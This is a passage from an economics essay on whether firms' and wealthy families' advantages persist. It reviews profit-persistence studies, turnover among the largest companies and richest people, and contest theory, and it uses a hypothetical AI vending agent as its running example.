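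Gschwandtner's selection of firms may have biased the results in the other direction. The method requires profits that tend to return to some level, so Gschwandtner dropped the roughly 40% of remaining survivors for which a statistical test did not detect that tendency. The dropped firms could include those whose gaps lasted longest, although Gschwandtner reports that results for all 187 survivors were not substantially different.

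The average slope for the 85 survivors was 0.34, and Gschwandtner gives the average in Mueller's book as 0.49. These are lower than the 0.62 and 0.74 implied by Fama and French's and Healy and colleagues' results, but the figures do not really conflict. A regression for a single firm puts any lasting difference into that firm's intercept, while measuring the gap from a level shared by similar firms makes the same difference look like slow fading. A single slope from either method cannot replace the firm's slope and intercept together.

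### Companies that last for decades

In *Survival and the ergodicity of corporate profitability*, Mundt, Alfarano and Milaković (2020) reached a different conclusion about long-lived companies. They studied 5,266 listed US firms outside banking. Only 498 lasted from 1980 to 2012, but these held 72% of the sample's assets on average. The survivors' median return on assets was about 9.5%, and yearly returns were typically about 6 points above or below that.

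Mundt and colleagues compared each survivor's 33 yearly returns with the returns of all survivors in each single year. A firm with a lasting edge should have returns centred above the group's. They found a consistent difference for only 34 of the 498 firms (6.8%), and chance alone would produce about 5%. They describe the returns as ergodic, meaning that one firm's returns over many years are distributed like all the firms' returns in a single year.

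Larger and more productive firms tended to earn more among those that lasted between 10 and 17 years, but size, market share and productivity made little or no difference among firms that lasted 26 years or longer. This counts against the idea that established companies earn higher returns because they are big, which is one way a lead could reinforce itself.

It is harder to conclude that no survivor had a lasting edge. A company's good and bad years come in runs, so at a persistence of 0.62, a 33-year record contains about as much information as eight independent years. With swings this large, the test would often miss a firm whose true average was 5 points above the group's. If such a firm could reinvest all its profits, it would be more than four times as rich as a typical survivor after 33 years. Still, if a third of the survivors had edges that large, well over 6.8% of them would probably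 have failed the test. Lasting edges among these companies were probably smaller than 5 points, or less common than Cable and Gschwandtner's figures suggest.

Nine firms differed from the rest by more than chance would probably explain. Two of them usually lost money, and one of those, Comprehensive Care, filed for bankruptcy in 2020. Two others, Texas Pacific Land and Great Northern Iron, were trusts with extraordinary profit margins. Competitors could do little to reduce their profits, but the trusts had no way to expand, so their advantage could not compound. St. Jude Medical, a medical device maker, had unusually high returns until Abbott Laboratories bought it in 2017.

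Mundt and colleagues suggest that the market tends to remove persistent outliers through bankruptcy and takeover. Bankruptcy removes businesses that lose money, while a takeover of a very profitable company transfers its advantage to the buyer at a price that reflects it. The company's high return no longer appears separately in the data, even though competition has not eroded it. Takeovers matter because most companies that disappear do so through changes of ownership. Mundt and colleagues cite research that attributes only about 8% of disappearances to bankruptcy and liquidation.

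Their result also applies only to companies that survive, and they note that their model cannot predict which ones will. Someone looking at a profitable young firm in 1980 could not have known whether it would be one of the 498.

### Whether persistence has risen since 1980

Some economists think large companies have become harder to challenge. Mundt and colleagues cite Jan Eeckhout's book *The Profit Paradox* (2021), which argues that corporations gained considerable market power over the same decades. If so, their excess profits might last longer than they used to.

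In *Evolution of Profit Persistence in the US*, Gschwandtner (2004) looked for such a change in four overlapping periods, drawing a new sample of large manufacturers for each so that newcomers such as Microsoft could enter. For each period, the table gives the average slope, then the profits of the most profitable third of firms at the start and in the long-run projection, as percentages above the norm.

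| Period | Average slope | Top third at the start | Top third in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–72 | 0.22 | 39% | 15% |
| 1960–80 | 0.18 | 73% | 42% |
| 1970–90 | 0.02 | 95% | 43% |
| 1980–99 | 0.04 | 106% | 70% |

The fall in the slopes suggests that competition became stronger, and Gschwandtner connects it with the opening of the US economy to imports. The small rise at the end is not statistically significant. The last column, however, suggests that competition became weaker. By the 1980s and 1990s, a highly profitable firm reached its long-run rate very quickly, but that rate was much further above the norm than before. The share of firms with a long-run rate more than double the norm rose from 1% in the first period to 20% in the last.

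Both trends may be partly artificial. Slopes estimated from about twenty years of data tend to be too low, by roughly 0.12 if the true slope is 0.5, which helps to explain why these slopes are smaller than the fifty-year average of 0.34. The same bias should affect all four periods, so it doesn't explain the fall. The profit scores are percentages of the median return in the economy, so they grow if the median falls. A company that earns 10% is 100% above a median of 5%, but 150% above a median of 4%.

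Data from Mundt and colleagues provide some evidence against a rise in profit persistence. Among the surviving companies they studied, the spread of returns was nearly the same every year from 1980 to 2012, with no sign of a growing group at the top. Baaij, De Jong and Van Dalen (2008) describe research on changes in persistence as mixed.

More recent figures mostly measure the size of excess profits. Mauboussin and Callahan found that the gap between US companies' return on capital and their cost of capital reached a 30-year high in 2021, then fell sharply in 2022 as interest rates rose. From 2018 to 2022, the top tenth of companies earned about $890 billion a year above their cost of capital. The total for all companies was lower, at $723 billion, because many others earned less than their cost of capital. These figures don't show whether the same companies earned excess profits for long.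 The evidence that profits fade more slowly than they did before 1980 is weak. The evidence that the most profitable companies now settle at a higher level of profitability is stronger, though it comes largely from data that end in 1999.

### What the exceptions do to the argument

Rivals erode most companies' edges faster than those edges compound, but the conclusion that nobody gets far ahead requires this to be true of every company. A 10-point edge in annual return that fades at Fama and French's rate leaves a firm only 1.3 times as rich as a normal competitor, while a permanent 2-point edge makes it 2.7 times as rich after fifty years. If 75 of 100 firms had the fading edge and 25 had the permanent one, the average edge would shrink quickly, but after fifty years the 25 richest firms would all be those with the permanent edge.

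Companies whose high profits last also seem to keep them mostly because rivals cannot get in, and less because rivals are slow. Large market shares and products that buyers see as different make it hard to enter a market or copy a product, and working faster does not necessarily get a rival past these obstacles. The vending agent's better forecast gives it no such protection, so its edge would probably fade like most others. It would be more like the exceptions if it spent its early profits on exclusive contracts for every busy lobby in town.

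## Turnover among the largest companies and the richest people

People who doubt that advantages last often point out how few names on an old list of leading companies or rich families are on the current one. This comparison measures turnover, the rate at which members of a top group lose their places, but not concentration, the share of all sales, assets or wealth that the group holds, whoever its members are.

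Suppose ten companies share an industry with sales of $100 million a year. The two largest, A and B, sell $15 million each, and the other eight sell $8.75 million each. Twenty years later C and D sell $30 million each, and the other eight, now including A and B, sell $5 million each. Turnover among the top two is complete, but their share of sales has doubled from 30% to 60%. Their lead has also grown, since A sold 1.7 times as much as a typical rival and C sells six times as much. High turnover therefore doesn't show that there is a cap on how far ahead a company can get, because C is far ahead until another company replaces it.

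### The largest companies

*Superstar Firms Through the Generations* (Ma, Pugsley and colleagues, 2025) compares the largest US manufacturing and mining companies on *Fortune* magazine's lists for 1955 and 2018. The 2018 list includes 388 such companies, so the comparison uses the top 388 from 1955. Of those, 21% were still on the list in 2018. Another 21% belonged to a company on the list that had bought them, as PepsiCo bought Quaker Oats, and 22% had been sold to foreign buyers, which the list excludes.

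If companies dropped out at a steady rate, a survival rate of 21% after 63 years would mean that half of any group drops out every 28 years. The figure rises to about 50 years if we count companies bought by another listed company as survivors, and to nearly 100 if we also count those bought by foreign companies. Which figure best reflects competition depends on why the owners sold. Dow Chemical bought Union Carbide after accidents and poor performance, and U.S. Steel bought National Steel out of bankruptcy, so both companies may well have lost to competitors before they were sold. Other companies may have been thriving when their owners sold.

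Ma and colleagues looked up when each company was founded, and added a list of the 500 largest industrial companies of 1917. Although the companies changed, the founding dates on all three lists cluster between 1880 and 1920. The median company was 30 years old in 1917, 57 in 1955 and 98 in 2018. Of the 388 industrial companies on the 2018 list, 137 were founded in those four decades, but only 50 of the 137 were among the largest in 1955. Others of about the same age, such as Clorox, Harley-Davidson and Xerox, joined the largest companies later.

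Ma and colleagues built a model to explain how a generation of companies can stay ahead while its members come and go. In the late nineteenth century, production methods that worked best on a large scale became much cheaper to adopt. New companies could choose these methods, while existing ones were too rigid to switch. The new companies then improved with experience, which kept them ahead of later entrants. In the model, a modest amount of this learning is enough to reproduce the pattern. Random changes in each company's productivity, of a size economists commonly assume, produce about as much turnover as there is in the lists.

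The pattern also appears in Germany, where manufacturers invested in large plants as the Americans did, but not in Britain, where fewer did. It does not appear among US retailers and wholesalers either. The top 50 companies there have always been about 60 to 70 years old on average, because newer companies keep replacing older ones. Ma and colleagues' model fits retail best with no learning, and they suggest that rivals may find it easier to imitate a shop than a factory. The vending agent is a retailer, so its early lead would probably not last. An AI system that was early with a method as hard to copy as mass production might belong to a generation that stayed ahead for decades, though any one member could still fall behind.

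Over shorter periods, the group of most profitable companies changes faster than the group of largest ones. In *The Changing Structure of Corporate Profits*, Frank and Gao (2025) sorted US listed companies into fifths by profit, after deducting tax and a charge for the capital each company used, and separately into fifths by total assets. They looked at the companies again five years later. Their figures cover 1971 to 2022.

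| Starting in the top fifth | Still there after 5 years | Moved to a lower fifth | Left the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| By profit | 33% | 38% | 30% |
| By size | 70% | about 9% | 21% |

The last column covers companies that disappeared through merger, bankruptcy or other causes. Among the rest, 89% of the largest companies kept their place, but only 47% of the most profitable did. We would expect this if competition wears away a company's excess return but leaves it with the assets it has already built up.

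Frank and Gao found almost the same figures for the years since 2000 alone. Still 33% of the most profitable companies kept their place, as did 67% of the largest. They take this as evidence against the view that weaker antitrust enforcement has let leading companies entrench themselves. It is good evidence about large companies in general. But each group is a fifth of all listed companies, which is hundreds of firms, so a few giants could have become much harder to dislodge without noticeably changing the percentages.

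They also found that far fewer new companies have joined the stock market since 2000. They attribute this to rules that made listing more expensive and to better funding for private companies, rather than to less competition. Large companies have meanwhile moved further above the median in size and profitability, partly because they can borrow more cheaply. Since 2000, large and highly profitable companies have paid about 7% interest on their debt, against 19% for equally profitable small companies. Some of that gap may reflect lenders' views of risk, but size still lowers borrowing costs.

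The evidence is mixed on whether turnover among leading companies is rising or falling. *Schumpeterian Dynamism or Socialization* (Van Esbroeck, 2025) finds that it has risen in the United States since 1950, and that the chance of staying at the top of the Brussels stock exchange has been fairly stable for almost two centuries. *Some facts on business dynamism among market leaders* (Calligaris, Criscuolo and colleagues, 2025) covers 15 European countries from 2000 to 2019. It measures how entrenched the leaders were, how well they kept their ranks and how much market shares moved, and it counts companies with the same owner as one so that a leader replaced by a sister company is not treated as having lost to a rival. Leaders' positions were about as open to challenge at the end of the period as at the start, with some signs that they had become less so. Another OECD paper, *Concentration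 and business dynamics in product markets*, covers 2012 to 2021 and finds a clearer fall in turnover in Europe, along with a rise in concentration.

Van Esbroeck also found that a company's chance of staying at the top hardly depends on its rank within the top group. This fits better with sudden events that can hit a company of any rank, such as a takeover or a new technology, than with gradual erosion by competition, which should push out the lowest-ranked companies first and the largest much later. Companies that had been at the top for longer had a slight advantage, but otherwise departures looked like a Poisson process, in which the risk of leaving is the same every year. At a constant 3% yearly risk, a company would last 33 years on average, and one that had already lasted 33 years could expect another 33.

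### A century of rising concentration

Different companies entered the top group over time, but the group's share of corporate assets grew. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) measures this growth with US tax statistics from 1918 to 2018. Since the early 1930s, the largest 1% of corporations have increased their share of all corporate assets from 70% to 97%, and the largest 0.1% from 47% to 88%. In manufacturing, the 100 largest companies held about 20% of the assets in 1909 and more than 50% by the 1970s. After that, concentration rose faster in services, retail and wholesale.

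The United States shares this pattern with other rich economies. The National Bureau of Economic Research digest *Long-Run Evolution of the Size Distribution of Businesses* (2026) summarises a study of ten of them. In many, the largest 1% of companies by sales now make about 80% of all sales, up from about 50% in the early twentieth century. The share of jobs at the largest 1% of employers, however, has stayed at roughly half. The researchers suggest that large companies have increasingly replaced workers with machines, particularly in manufacturing.

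US industry roughly followed the two-company example. About four-fifths of the leaders of 1955 lost their separate places on the list of largest companies, while the companies on the list grew as a share of the economy. Kwon and colleagues caution that higher concentration can go with either more or less competition. A supermarket chain that opens in a hundred new towns raises national concentration but gives shoppers in each town another choice.

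Concentration also did not depend on rising profitability. Corporate profits as a share of sales collapsed in the Great Depression, recovered in the 1940s, drifted down until the 1980s and have risen slightly since, with no long-run trend. A top group can increase its share by growing faster at ordinary returns, just as an agent with no edge can outgrow a rival by reinvesting more. The profit regressions in the previous section would not detect either case.

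### The richest people

*Decomposing the Growth of Top Wealth Shares* (Gomez, 2023) presents a way to measure how much of the growth in the very rich's share of wealth comes from people already at the top and how much from newcomers. Suppose a country's total wealth stays at $100 million and its top group is the two richest people, Anna with $20 million and Ben with $10 million. A year later, Anna has $22 million, Ben has $6 million, and Carla has gone from $9 million to $14 million and taken Ben's place.

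The group's share has grown from 30% to 36%, a rise of 20%. The combined wealth of Anna and Ben, the original members, has fallen from $30 million to $28 million, and this fall of about 7% is the within term. Carla has $8 million more than the man she replaced, which adds about 27% of the original $30 million and is the between term. A demography term covers deaths and population growth, neither of which occurs here. The group became richer even though its original members together became poorer.

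Gomez applied the split to *Forbes*'s yearly list of the 400 richest Americans, using a fixed fraction of the population that came to 264 households in 1983 and 400 in 2017. The figures come from an earlier draft, *Displacement and the Rise in Top Wealth Inequality* (2016, revised until 2019). The group's share of US wealth grew by 3.9% a year. The within term contributed 1.9 points, the between term 2.3 and demography −0.3. Slightly more than half the growth therefore came from changes in who belonged to the group. Fewer than 10% of the households on the 1983 list were still on it in 2017.

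A newcomer need not be better at anything to have this effect. In Gomez's simplest model, every rich household has the same average growth and differs only in luck, and the between term is

½ × (ζ − 1) × ν²

Here ν is the spread of yearly growth rates among the rich, about 27%, and ζ describes how quickly fortunes thin out towards the top. With ζ at 1.5, about a third as many people have at least $2 billion as have at least $1 billion. The formula gives about 2% a year, close to the 2.3% in the data. A wider spread of growth rates raises turnover and, in the long run, concentration, so Gomez concludes that the two can rise together. Higher average growth among the rich would instead raise concentration and lower turnover.

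The between term shrank from 3.0% a year in 1983–1993 to 1.4% in 2005–2016. Gomez attributes about half of this fall to a narrower spread of growth rates, and the rest to the gap that had already opened between the very rich and everyone else. In a more unequal country, a newcomer needs more luck to reach the top, so concentration can itself slow turnover.

In *Supplement to “Decomposing the Growth of Top Wealth Shares”* (2023), Gomez made the same split for billionaires in three countries between 2010 and 2017. The first four columns give average yearly percentages, and the last gives each year's newcomers, excluding heirs, as a share of the group.

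| | Growth of the group's share | Within | Between | Demography | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.1 | 3.1 | 1.4 | −1.4 | 8.2% |
| China | 1.0 | −2.5 | 4.2 | −0.8 | 17.6% |
| Russia | 8.0 | 6.9 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 10.6% |

China's billionaires had the most turnover. Their fortunes grew by 9.1% a year, but Chinese household wealth per head grew faster, so the share held by those already at the top fell, and newcomers more than made up for the fall. In Russia newcomers also arrived more often than in the United States, yet the group's share rose by 8% a year, nearly all of it because of people already in the group. Turnover was a poor guide to how fast the top share grew, although estimates of how much people already at the top contributed are very uncertain, because the Chinese and Russian groups are small and the period covers only seven years.

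Turnover among the richest people doesn't show how they made their money, since a fortune built on political connections can displace another as easily as one built on a better product. In *Top-End Wealth Accumulation*, Remington uses the *Forbes* lists to examine how far political institutions, as opposed to markets, shape the largest fortunes.

### Whether great fortunes last

Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that inherited wealth will grow more dominant because the return on capital exceeds the growth of the economy. Arnott, Bernstein and Wu (2015), in *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth*, reply that fortunes do not compound this way because owners and heirs run them down. Only 34 of the people on the first *Forbes* list, in 1982, were still on it in 2014. Many of the others had died, so Arnott and colleagues also searched the 2014 list for relatives with the same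 surname, and found members of 69 of the original 297 families. They estimate that newcomers take over about 3% of the list's wealth from established families every year.

However, a family can drop off the list without losing its fortune. The poorest person on the 1982 list had $75 million, equal to $187 million in 2014 prices, while the poorest in 2014 had about $1.5 billion. A family that started at the bottom of the list in 1982 and became five times as rich after inflation would have dropped off it by 2014. Gomez found that 70% of the households that fell out of the fixed top group were still among the 400.

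Arnott and colleagues' figures also allow a less reassuring reading, in which the families who stayed on the list gained enough wealth to more than make up for the three-quarters who left. The 69 families that remained held 39% of the list's wealth in 2014. At Gomez's rate of 3.9% a year, the list's share of US wealth would have grown about 3.4 times in 32 years. The 69 families would then have owned about 1.3 times as large a share of the country's wealth as all the families on the original list did in 1982. The calculation is rough because Gomez's group is smaller than the full list in the early years, and it also counts any new business that a relative built.

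The older cases have a similar problem. The Rockefeller fortune fell from nearly two million times US output per person in 1918 to 51,000 times in 2014, a drop of 97%. But the 2014 figure counts only David Rockefeller, the last family member on the *Forbes* list, although there were hundreds of Rockefellers by then. Arnott and colleagues also calculate that the ten richest families of 1918 lost half their relative wealth about every 13 years. The ten richest families in any year tend to include some whose luck has just peaked, so part of the decline that follows is regression to the mean.

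Fernholz and Hagler (2024), in *Rising Inequality and Declining Mobility in the Forbes 400*, traced family ties instead of surnames, so the Jobs family stayed in the data when Steve Jobs died and his widow inherited. The correlation between the 200 richest families' ranks and their ranks five years later rose from about 0.55 in the late 1980s to more than 0.7 after 2010, meaning that families were keeping their ranks better. Fewer new families entered the top 50 or the top 100, and the top 50 families' share of all the wealth in the data rose from about 35% in 1985 to almost 55% in 2020.

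This counts against the idea that great fortunes are disappearing faster than they used to. Fernholz and Hagler mention three possible causes. The richest families may have earned higher returns, more people on the early lists may have died, or *Forbes* may have become better at finding the rich, so that fewer appear suddenly. They also cite Korom, Lutter and Beckert, who used the same lists to argue that family wealth remains important. Arnott and colleagues have stronger evidence about the newcomers, who on average inherited only about a quarter of their wealth.

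### What shrinks a fortune

Arnott and colleagues compare the 1982 families with an imaginary investor who put 60% of a fortune in American shares and 40% in bonds, spent nothing and paid no tax. The investor would have had 28 times as much by 2014, while the families' wealth grew about sixfold, allowing for likely losses among those who left the list. The gap of about five percentage points a year reflects the drain on the families' holdings, such as spending and taxes, together with any poor investing. If an agent 7.4 times as rich as its rival lost five points a year more than the rival, its lead would disappear in 40 years. Whether an AI agent would face such a drain depends on what the drain consists of.

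A founder gets rich from one exceptional business, but the heirs mostly own shares, bonds and property, which earn ordinary returns. Many investors do worse. Arnott and colleagues cite research that found people who held US mutual funds earned 2.8 percentage points a year less than the funds themselves, largely because they bought after good years and sold after bad ones. An AI agent's return would also fall towards ordinary levels once it had more money than it could invest at above-normal returns, as the vending agent's would when it ran out of busy lobbies. But it might avoid the fees and the panic selling, and an ordinary return is enough to preserve a lead.

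**Undiversified risk.** Gomez found that the fortunes on the *Forbes* list move about as much as if each were spread over only five unrelated companies. Large swings slow compounding even when the average return is good. A fortune that gains 27% one year and loses 27% the next ends up about 7% smaller, although its average return was zero. With the variation in returns Gomez measured, this lowers a typical fortune's growth by about 3.6 points a year, one of the largest reductions on this list. The full reduction would apply to an AI agent that reinvested all its profits in the one activity it was good at. The agent could avoid this by diversifying, but then only part of its money would earn the excess return.

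Heirs often spend a great deal, and expect their standard of living to rise with everybody else's. An AI agent has no household to support, and the cost of its computing power is already deducted from its return. Withdrawals by its owner matter more. A company that owns a trading agent will probably withdraw the profits, as the managers of the Medallion fund did, and this could be a heavier drain than any human family's spending. The drain would be absent if the agent controlled its own budget, or if the owner preferred to let the money grow.

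**Tax.** Taxes on income and capital gains fall on whoever legally owns the assets, so they would reach an agent's holdings through the person or company that owns them. They would also reach its competitors, and a tax that everyone pays at the same rate slows growth without closing the gap between them. Estate tax is due when somebody dies, so a company headed by an AI agent would never pay it. In Gomez's illustration, a 40% estate tax and a death rate of 1.5% a year together lower the top group's share by only about half a percent a year.

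Bill Gates has said that he will give away most of his wealth. American tax law encourages such giving, and Arnott and colleagues think the very rich compete with one another in it. An AI agent would give money away only if its instructions or goals led it to. If it sent money to copies of itself, its own balance would fall but the group's combined balance would not.

**Division among heirs.** If a fortune passes to two children in each generation, the amount each heir holds halves every 25 or 30 years, unless the children marry other heirs. This reduces the family's total wealth much less, because most of the money stays in the family. An AI agent could split its budget among several copies, but the split would make little difference if the copies kept acting together.

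Arnott and colleagues think fortunes decline mainly because founders' children seldom have the founders' talent. An AI model running a business can be as capable after ten years as it was at the start, although newer models may overtake it. But developers retire models much sooner than founders die. If the replacement takes over the accounts and the task, the fortune passes to a successor that is probably more able. If the owner shuts the business down, the agent loses everything at once. Neither outcome resembles the slow decline of the Vanderbilt fortune. When 120 Vanderbilt descendants held a reunion in 1973, none of them was a millionaire.

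A fortune can shrink because its owner has several children and goes through an expensive divorce, even if competition has no effect on it. Competition shrinks a fortune only by lowering its returns or adding to its risk. Causes that depend on human biology and family life would mostly not affect an AI agent's wealth, but risk and withdrawals by its owner could reduce that wealth more than they reduce a family's.

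### Whether turnover is evidence of competition

Luck and death can produce a great deal of turnover without any erosion of excess returns. Suppose a fortune is twice the amount needed to get on the *Forbes* list and on average grows exactly as fast as that amount, with an annual standard deviation of 27%. There is no excess return to erode, yet the fortune has a 35% chance of being too small for the list after ten years and a nearly two-thirds chance after 34. The average member of the 1982 list was 62, and would have been 97 in 2017. Together, chance and old age could leave fewer than a tenth of the original names on the list, which is about what happened.

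Competition may still have played a part. Fortunes rise and fall mostly with the value of particular companies, and some companies lose value because a rival has beaten them. Gomez reports two facts that fit Schumpeter's account of new people displacing old ones. Newcomers' companies file about twice as many patents as companies in the same industry and year that belong to households already at the top. And about four-fifths of the model's between term comes from differences between fortunes in the same industry, with relatively little from whole industries rising or falling, as when software overtakes oil. But two companies in the same industry can also diverge because one has found a better manager or lost a lawsuit.

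A better test is whether the wealth of the people at the top later grows more slowly than everyone else's, which is roughly what the within term measures. The term would be negative if competition were pushing their returns below the norm or if drains were using up their wealth. In the United States it was positive, at 1.9% a year, for more than three decades. This doesn't prove that the rich had a lasting edge. Arnott and colleagues point out that share and bond prices rose enormously over the same years, and the rich own most of the shares and bonds.

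Gomez compared the growth of each household's wealth in one year with its growth in the next, after allowing for lasting differences between households. The correlation was about −0.01, so unusually fast growth in one year did not predict unusually fast growth in the next. This does not show that rivals eliminate excess returns within a year, because share prices reflect expected profits in advance. When investors learn that a company has an advantage, its share price rises at once, and the founder becomes rich years before most of the profits arrive. Rivals may then take a decade to erode the advantage, but the founder's wealth falls only if they do so faster than investors had expected.

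For companies, Frank and Gao's comparison is more useful than a count of names because it shows that positions based on profit change much faster than positions based on size. But some of the movement in profit is noise, and mergers account for some of the departures. The comparison between countries in the previous section remains better evidence that competition erodes excess returns.

Ma and colleagues' data suggest that counting how many companies stay at the top can miss an important difference between sectors. One generation of companies stayed dominant in manufacturing but not in retail and wholesale, yet individual companies remained among the largest at almost the same rate in both. Nine of the 50 largest retailers and wholesalers of the mid-1950s, or 18%, were still among the 50 largest in 2018, compared with 21% of leading industrial companies.

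## What competing for a prize costs the competitors

Rivals can wear down an advantage after its holder starts to profit from it, as in the company data above. They can also use up a gain before anyone receives it, through what they spend competing for it. Suppose an airport will give one vending operator the exclusive right to sell in its terminals, and that right is worth $100,000 in extra profit. Ten operators draw up plans, build demonstration machines and take the airport's managers to lunch. If each spends $10,000, they will have spent the full $100,000 between them before the airport picks a winner.

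Economists call this extra profit a rent, which is income above what is needed to keep a resource in its present use. Rent dissipation is the loss of a rent through the resources competitors spend trying to win it. A contest here is a competition in which every participant pays for its effort and only the winner takes the prize. The ten operators gain nothing as a group, but the winner ends up $90,000 better off and each loser $10,000 worse off. Competition can therefore dissipate a rent completely and still leave one competitor well ahead.

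### Monopoly, theft and import licences

The economist Gordon Tullock was led to the idea by a puzzle he described in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (Tullock, 1967, reprinted 2008): studies kept finding very small costs from practices that economists normally deplore. Those studies counted the purchases that people gave up because a monopolist had raised the price, but left out the extra money that the remaining customers paid, because the monopolist gained what the customers lost.

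Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, compares monopoly with theft to explain what this leaves out. A stolen radio also only changes hands, but thieves spend time and tools on stealing, and householders spend money on locks. Firms likewise spend resources trying to get a monopoly. Posner assumes that they keep spending until the last dollar adds only a dollar to the monopoly's expected value, so the entire monopoly profit becomes a cost. An earlier study had put the loss from monopoly in US manufacturing at no more than 0.1% of national output. Adding the cost of competing for the monopolies raises the figure to about 3.4%.

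Posner did not trust that figure because the earlier study identified monopolies by their high rates of return, and a firm that paid full price for its monopoly would earn only a normal return. If it spends $10 million to obtain a monopoly that yields $1 million a year for ten years, its accountants will write off $1 million a year, which removes the extra profit from the books, but its customers still pay the monopoly price. A normal return in company accounts is therefore weak evidence that a firm lacks market power.

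Anne Krueger's *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974) describes how firms compete for rents that governments create by limiting imports. Where officials gave out licences for materials in proportion to factory size, firms could profit from building more factory space even while their existing space stood idle. Where officials divided licences among all the wholesalers who applied, too many small wholesalers entered the trade, and each earned about a normal return. Where officials used their own judgement, firms moved to the capital, hired officials' relatives or paid bribes. Competition continues even when firms pay bribes, because people then spend years in education and unemployment to get the jobs that attract them.

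Krueger estimated that rents came to 7.3% of India's national income in 1964, mostly from import licences. For Turkey in 1968, rents from import licences alone came to about 15% of national output. In a sample of Turkish imports, the licences were worth more than two and a half times what the goods had cost on arrival. These figures measure the size of the prizes. Krueger thought it difficult, if not impossible, to measure how hard people competed for them, and inferred from the size of the prizes that people must have competed.

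### The Tullock contest

Whether competitors really spend the whole value of a prize depends on how many there are and how much their spending affects the result. In 1980 Tullock proposed a formula that economists still use. A contestant who spends x has this chance of winning:

chance of winning = xʳ / (the sum of every contestant's spending, each raised to the power r)

The exponent r measures how much spending affects the chance of winning. If r is 1, the contest works like a raffle in which every dollar buys one ticket, so an operator who spends twice as much as a rival is twice as likely to win. If r is close to zero, all operators have nearly the same chance, whatever they spend.

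Take the raffle version of the airport contest. An operator who spends x, while its rivals together spend Y, expects to gain 100,000 × x / (x + Y) − x. It should keep spending until one more dollar adds exactly a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when

100,000 × Y / (x + Y)² = 1

If n operators are equally good, they all spend the same amount x, so each one's rivals spend Y = (n − 1)x in total. Each operator then spends $100,000 × (n − 1) / n², and together they spend a fraction (n − 1) / n of the prize. Two operators spend $25,000 each, or half of the prize in total, and each expects a profit of $25,000. Ten operators spend $9,000 each, or 90% of the prize in total, and each expects a profit of $1,000. As the number of operators grows, their total spending approaches the whole prize, which is Posner's complete dissipation.

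For other values of r, as long as r is not too large, the n rivals together spend a fraction r(n − 1) / n of the prize. Even two rivals spend the whole prize when r = 2, because effort then affects the outcome so strongly.

### When one competitor is slightly better

An agent with an edge gets more from each dollar it spends competing. Suppose one operator can do for $1.00 what its only rival does for $1.10. In the raffle, each spends about $24,900, but the better operator's money buys more tickets, so it wins 52% of the time. After subtracting its spending, it expects to keep about 27% of the prize, and its rival about 23%.

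In a raffle, the weaker operator can win by luck, whereas in an all-pay auction the highest effort always wins and the losers still pay. The Tullock contest becomes an all-pay auction as r grows without limit. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, work out how contestants should behave. A rival who guessed a contestant's spending could spend a dollar more, so each contestant has to be unpredictable. Two equal operators competing for $100,000 should each choose any amount between zero and $100,000 with equal probability. On average, they spend the whole prize between them and make no profit.

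In an all-pay auction for a $100,000 prize, the operator with the 10% cost advantage has an expected profit of about 9% of the prize, and its rival's expected profit is zero. The rival will never put in more than $100,000 of effort, because it would then lose money even if it won. The better operator can match that effort for about $90,900, so it could always win by spending slightly more, which would leave it about $9,100. In equilibrium it usually spends much less and sometimes loses, but its expected profit is the same.

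The table gives the share of the prize that each of two competitors expects to keep, after paying for its effort.

| Rival's extra cost | Raffle: better one keeps | Raffle: rival keeps | All-pay: better one keeps | All-pay: rival keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 27% | 23% | 9% | 0% |
| 50% | 36% | 16% | 33% | 0% |
| 100% | 44% | 11% | 50% | 0% |

*All-Pay Contests* (Siegel, 2008) extends the all-pay result to any number of prizes, to head starts and to competitors whose costs are low at one level of effort and high at another. It defines a competitor's reach as the highest effort it could make without losing money if it were sure to win. With m prizes, apart from special cases such as exact ties, each of the m competitors with the highest reach expects to gain what it would have left if it won by matching the next-highest reach. Everyone else expects to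 gain nothing.

Suppose the airport splits its terminals into two contracts worth $100,000 each. Two equally good operators compete for them against a third whose costs are 10% higher. The two good operators each keep about $9,100, because the third sets the level they have to beat. Without the third, each would win a contract at almost no cost. Adding a fourth operator with much higher costs would not change anyone's expected profit. Competition removes the part of the prize that the best losing rival could have matched, and the winner keeps the rest.

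If AI agents of similar ability supply the competition, their effect depends on the type of contest. In an all-pay contest, a hundred mediocre rivals reduce the best agent's expected profit no more than one does, while a single rival of nearly equal ability removes almost all of it. In the raffle, the number of rivals matters because each one buys tickets. Nine rivals with 10% higher costs would cut the better operator's expected profit to 3% of the prize, from 27% with one such rival. So a large field of slightly weaker competitors is a good check on an agent where luck decides much of the outcome, but a poor one where the best performance reliably wins.

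The rivals' spending does not reduce the cost advantage. If a similar contract came up every year, the better operator would make about $9,100 a year more than its rival until the rival learned to match its costs. Unless the prizes grow with the operator, though, it has limited room to earn more from this advantage, like the vending agent in a single town.

Chance can also separate two equal competitors even when dissipation reduces their expected profit to zero. On average, in the all-pay auction between equal operators, the winner spends about $66,700 and the loser about $33,300. The winner therefore gains about $33,300 and the loser loses the same amount, which leaves the winner about $66,700 ahead of the loser.

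### When a small lead ends the race

So far, all the competitors have chosen their efforts at the same time. If they can instead watch one another and give up, an early lead can stop the spending before it has used up much of the prize's value, an effect economists call pre-emption.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, is the standard treatment. In its simplest model, two equally efficient firms search for the same invention, and a firm's chance of finding it rises with the time it has already spent searching. The patent would pay for one firm's research but not for both. If one firm starts even a day earlier, the other does not enter.

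The result is surprising because the second firm would have almost the same chance of success. But the firm that started first always has more experience, so it will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival, and after that it will never quit. The second firm can foresee that it will eventually have to give up, so it saves money by giving up immediately. The leader then does its research as a monopolist and spends no more than it would have without a rival.

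The follower stays in the race if it has some chance of becoming the favourite, for example through a lucky early discovery. The paper calls this leapfrogging. The follower can also catch up if the leader sees its progress only after a delay. Fudenberg and colleagues model the delay by having each firm choose in each period to take no steps, one step or two, without seeing its rival's current choice. Taking two steps at once costs more than twice as much as taking one. If both firms finish in the same period, the firm that has taken more steps gets the patent, and if they are tied, each has an even chance of getting it.

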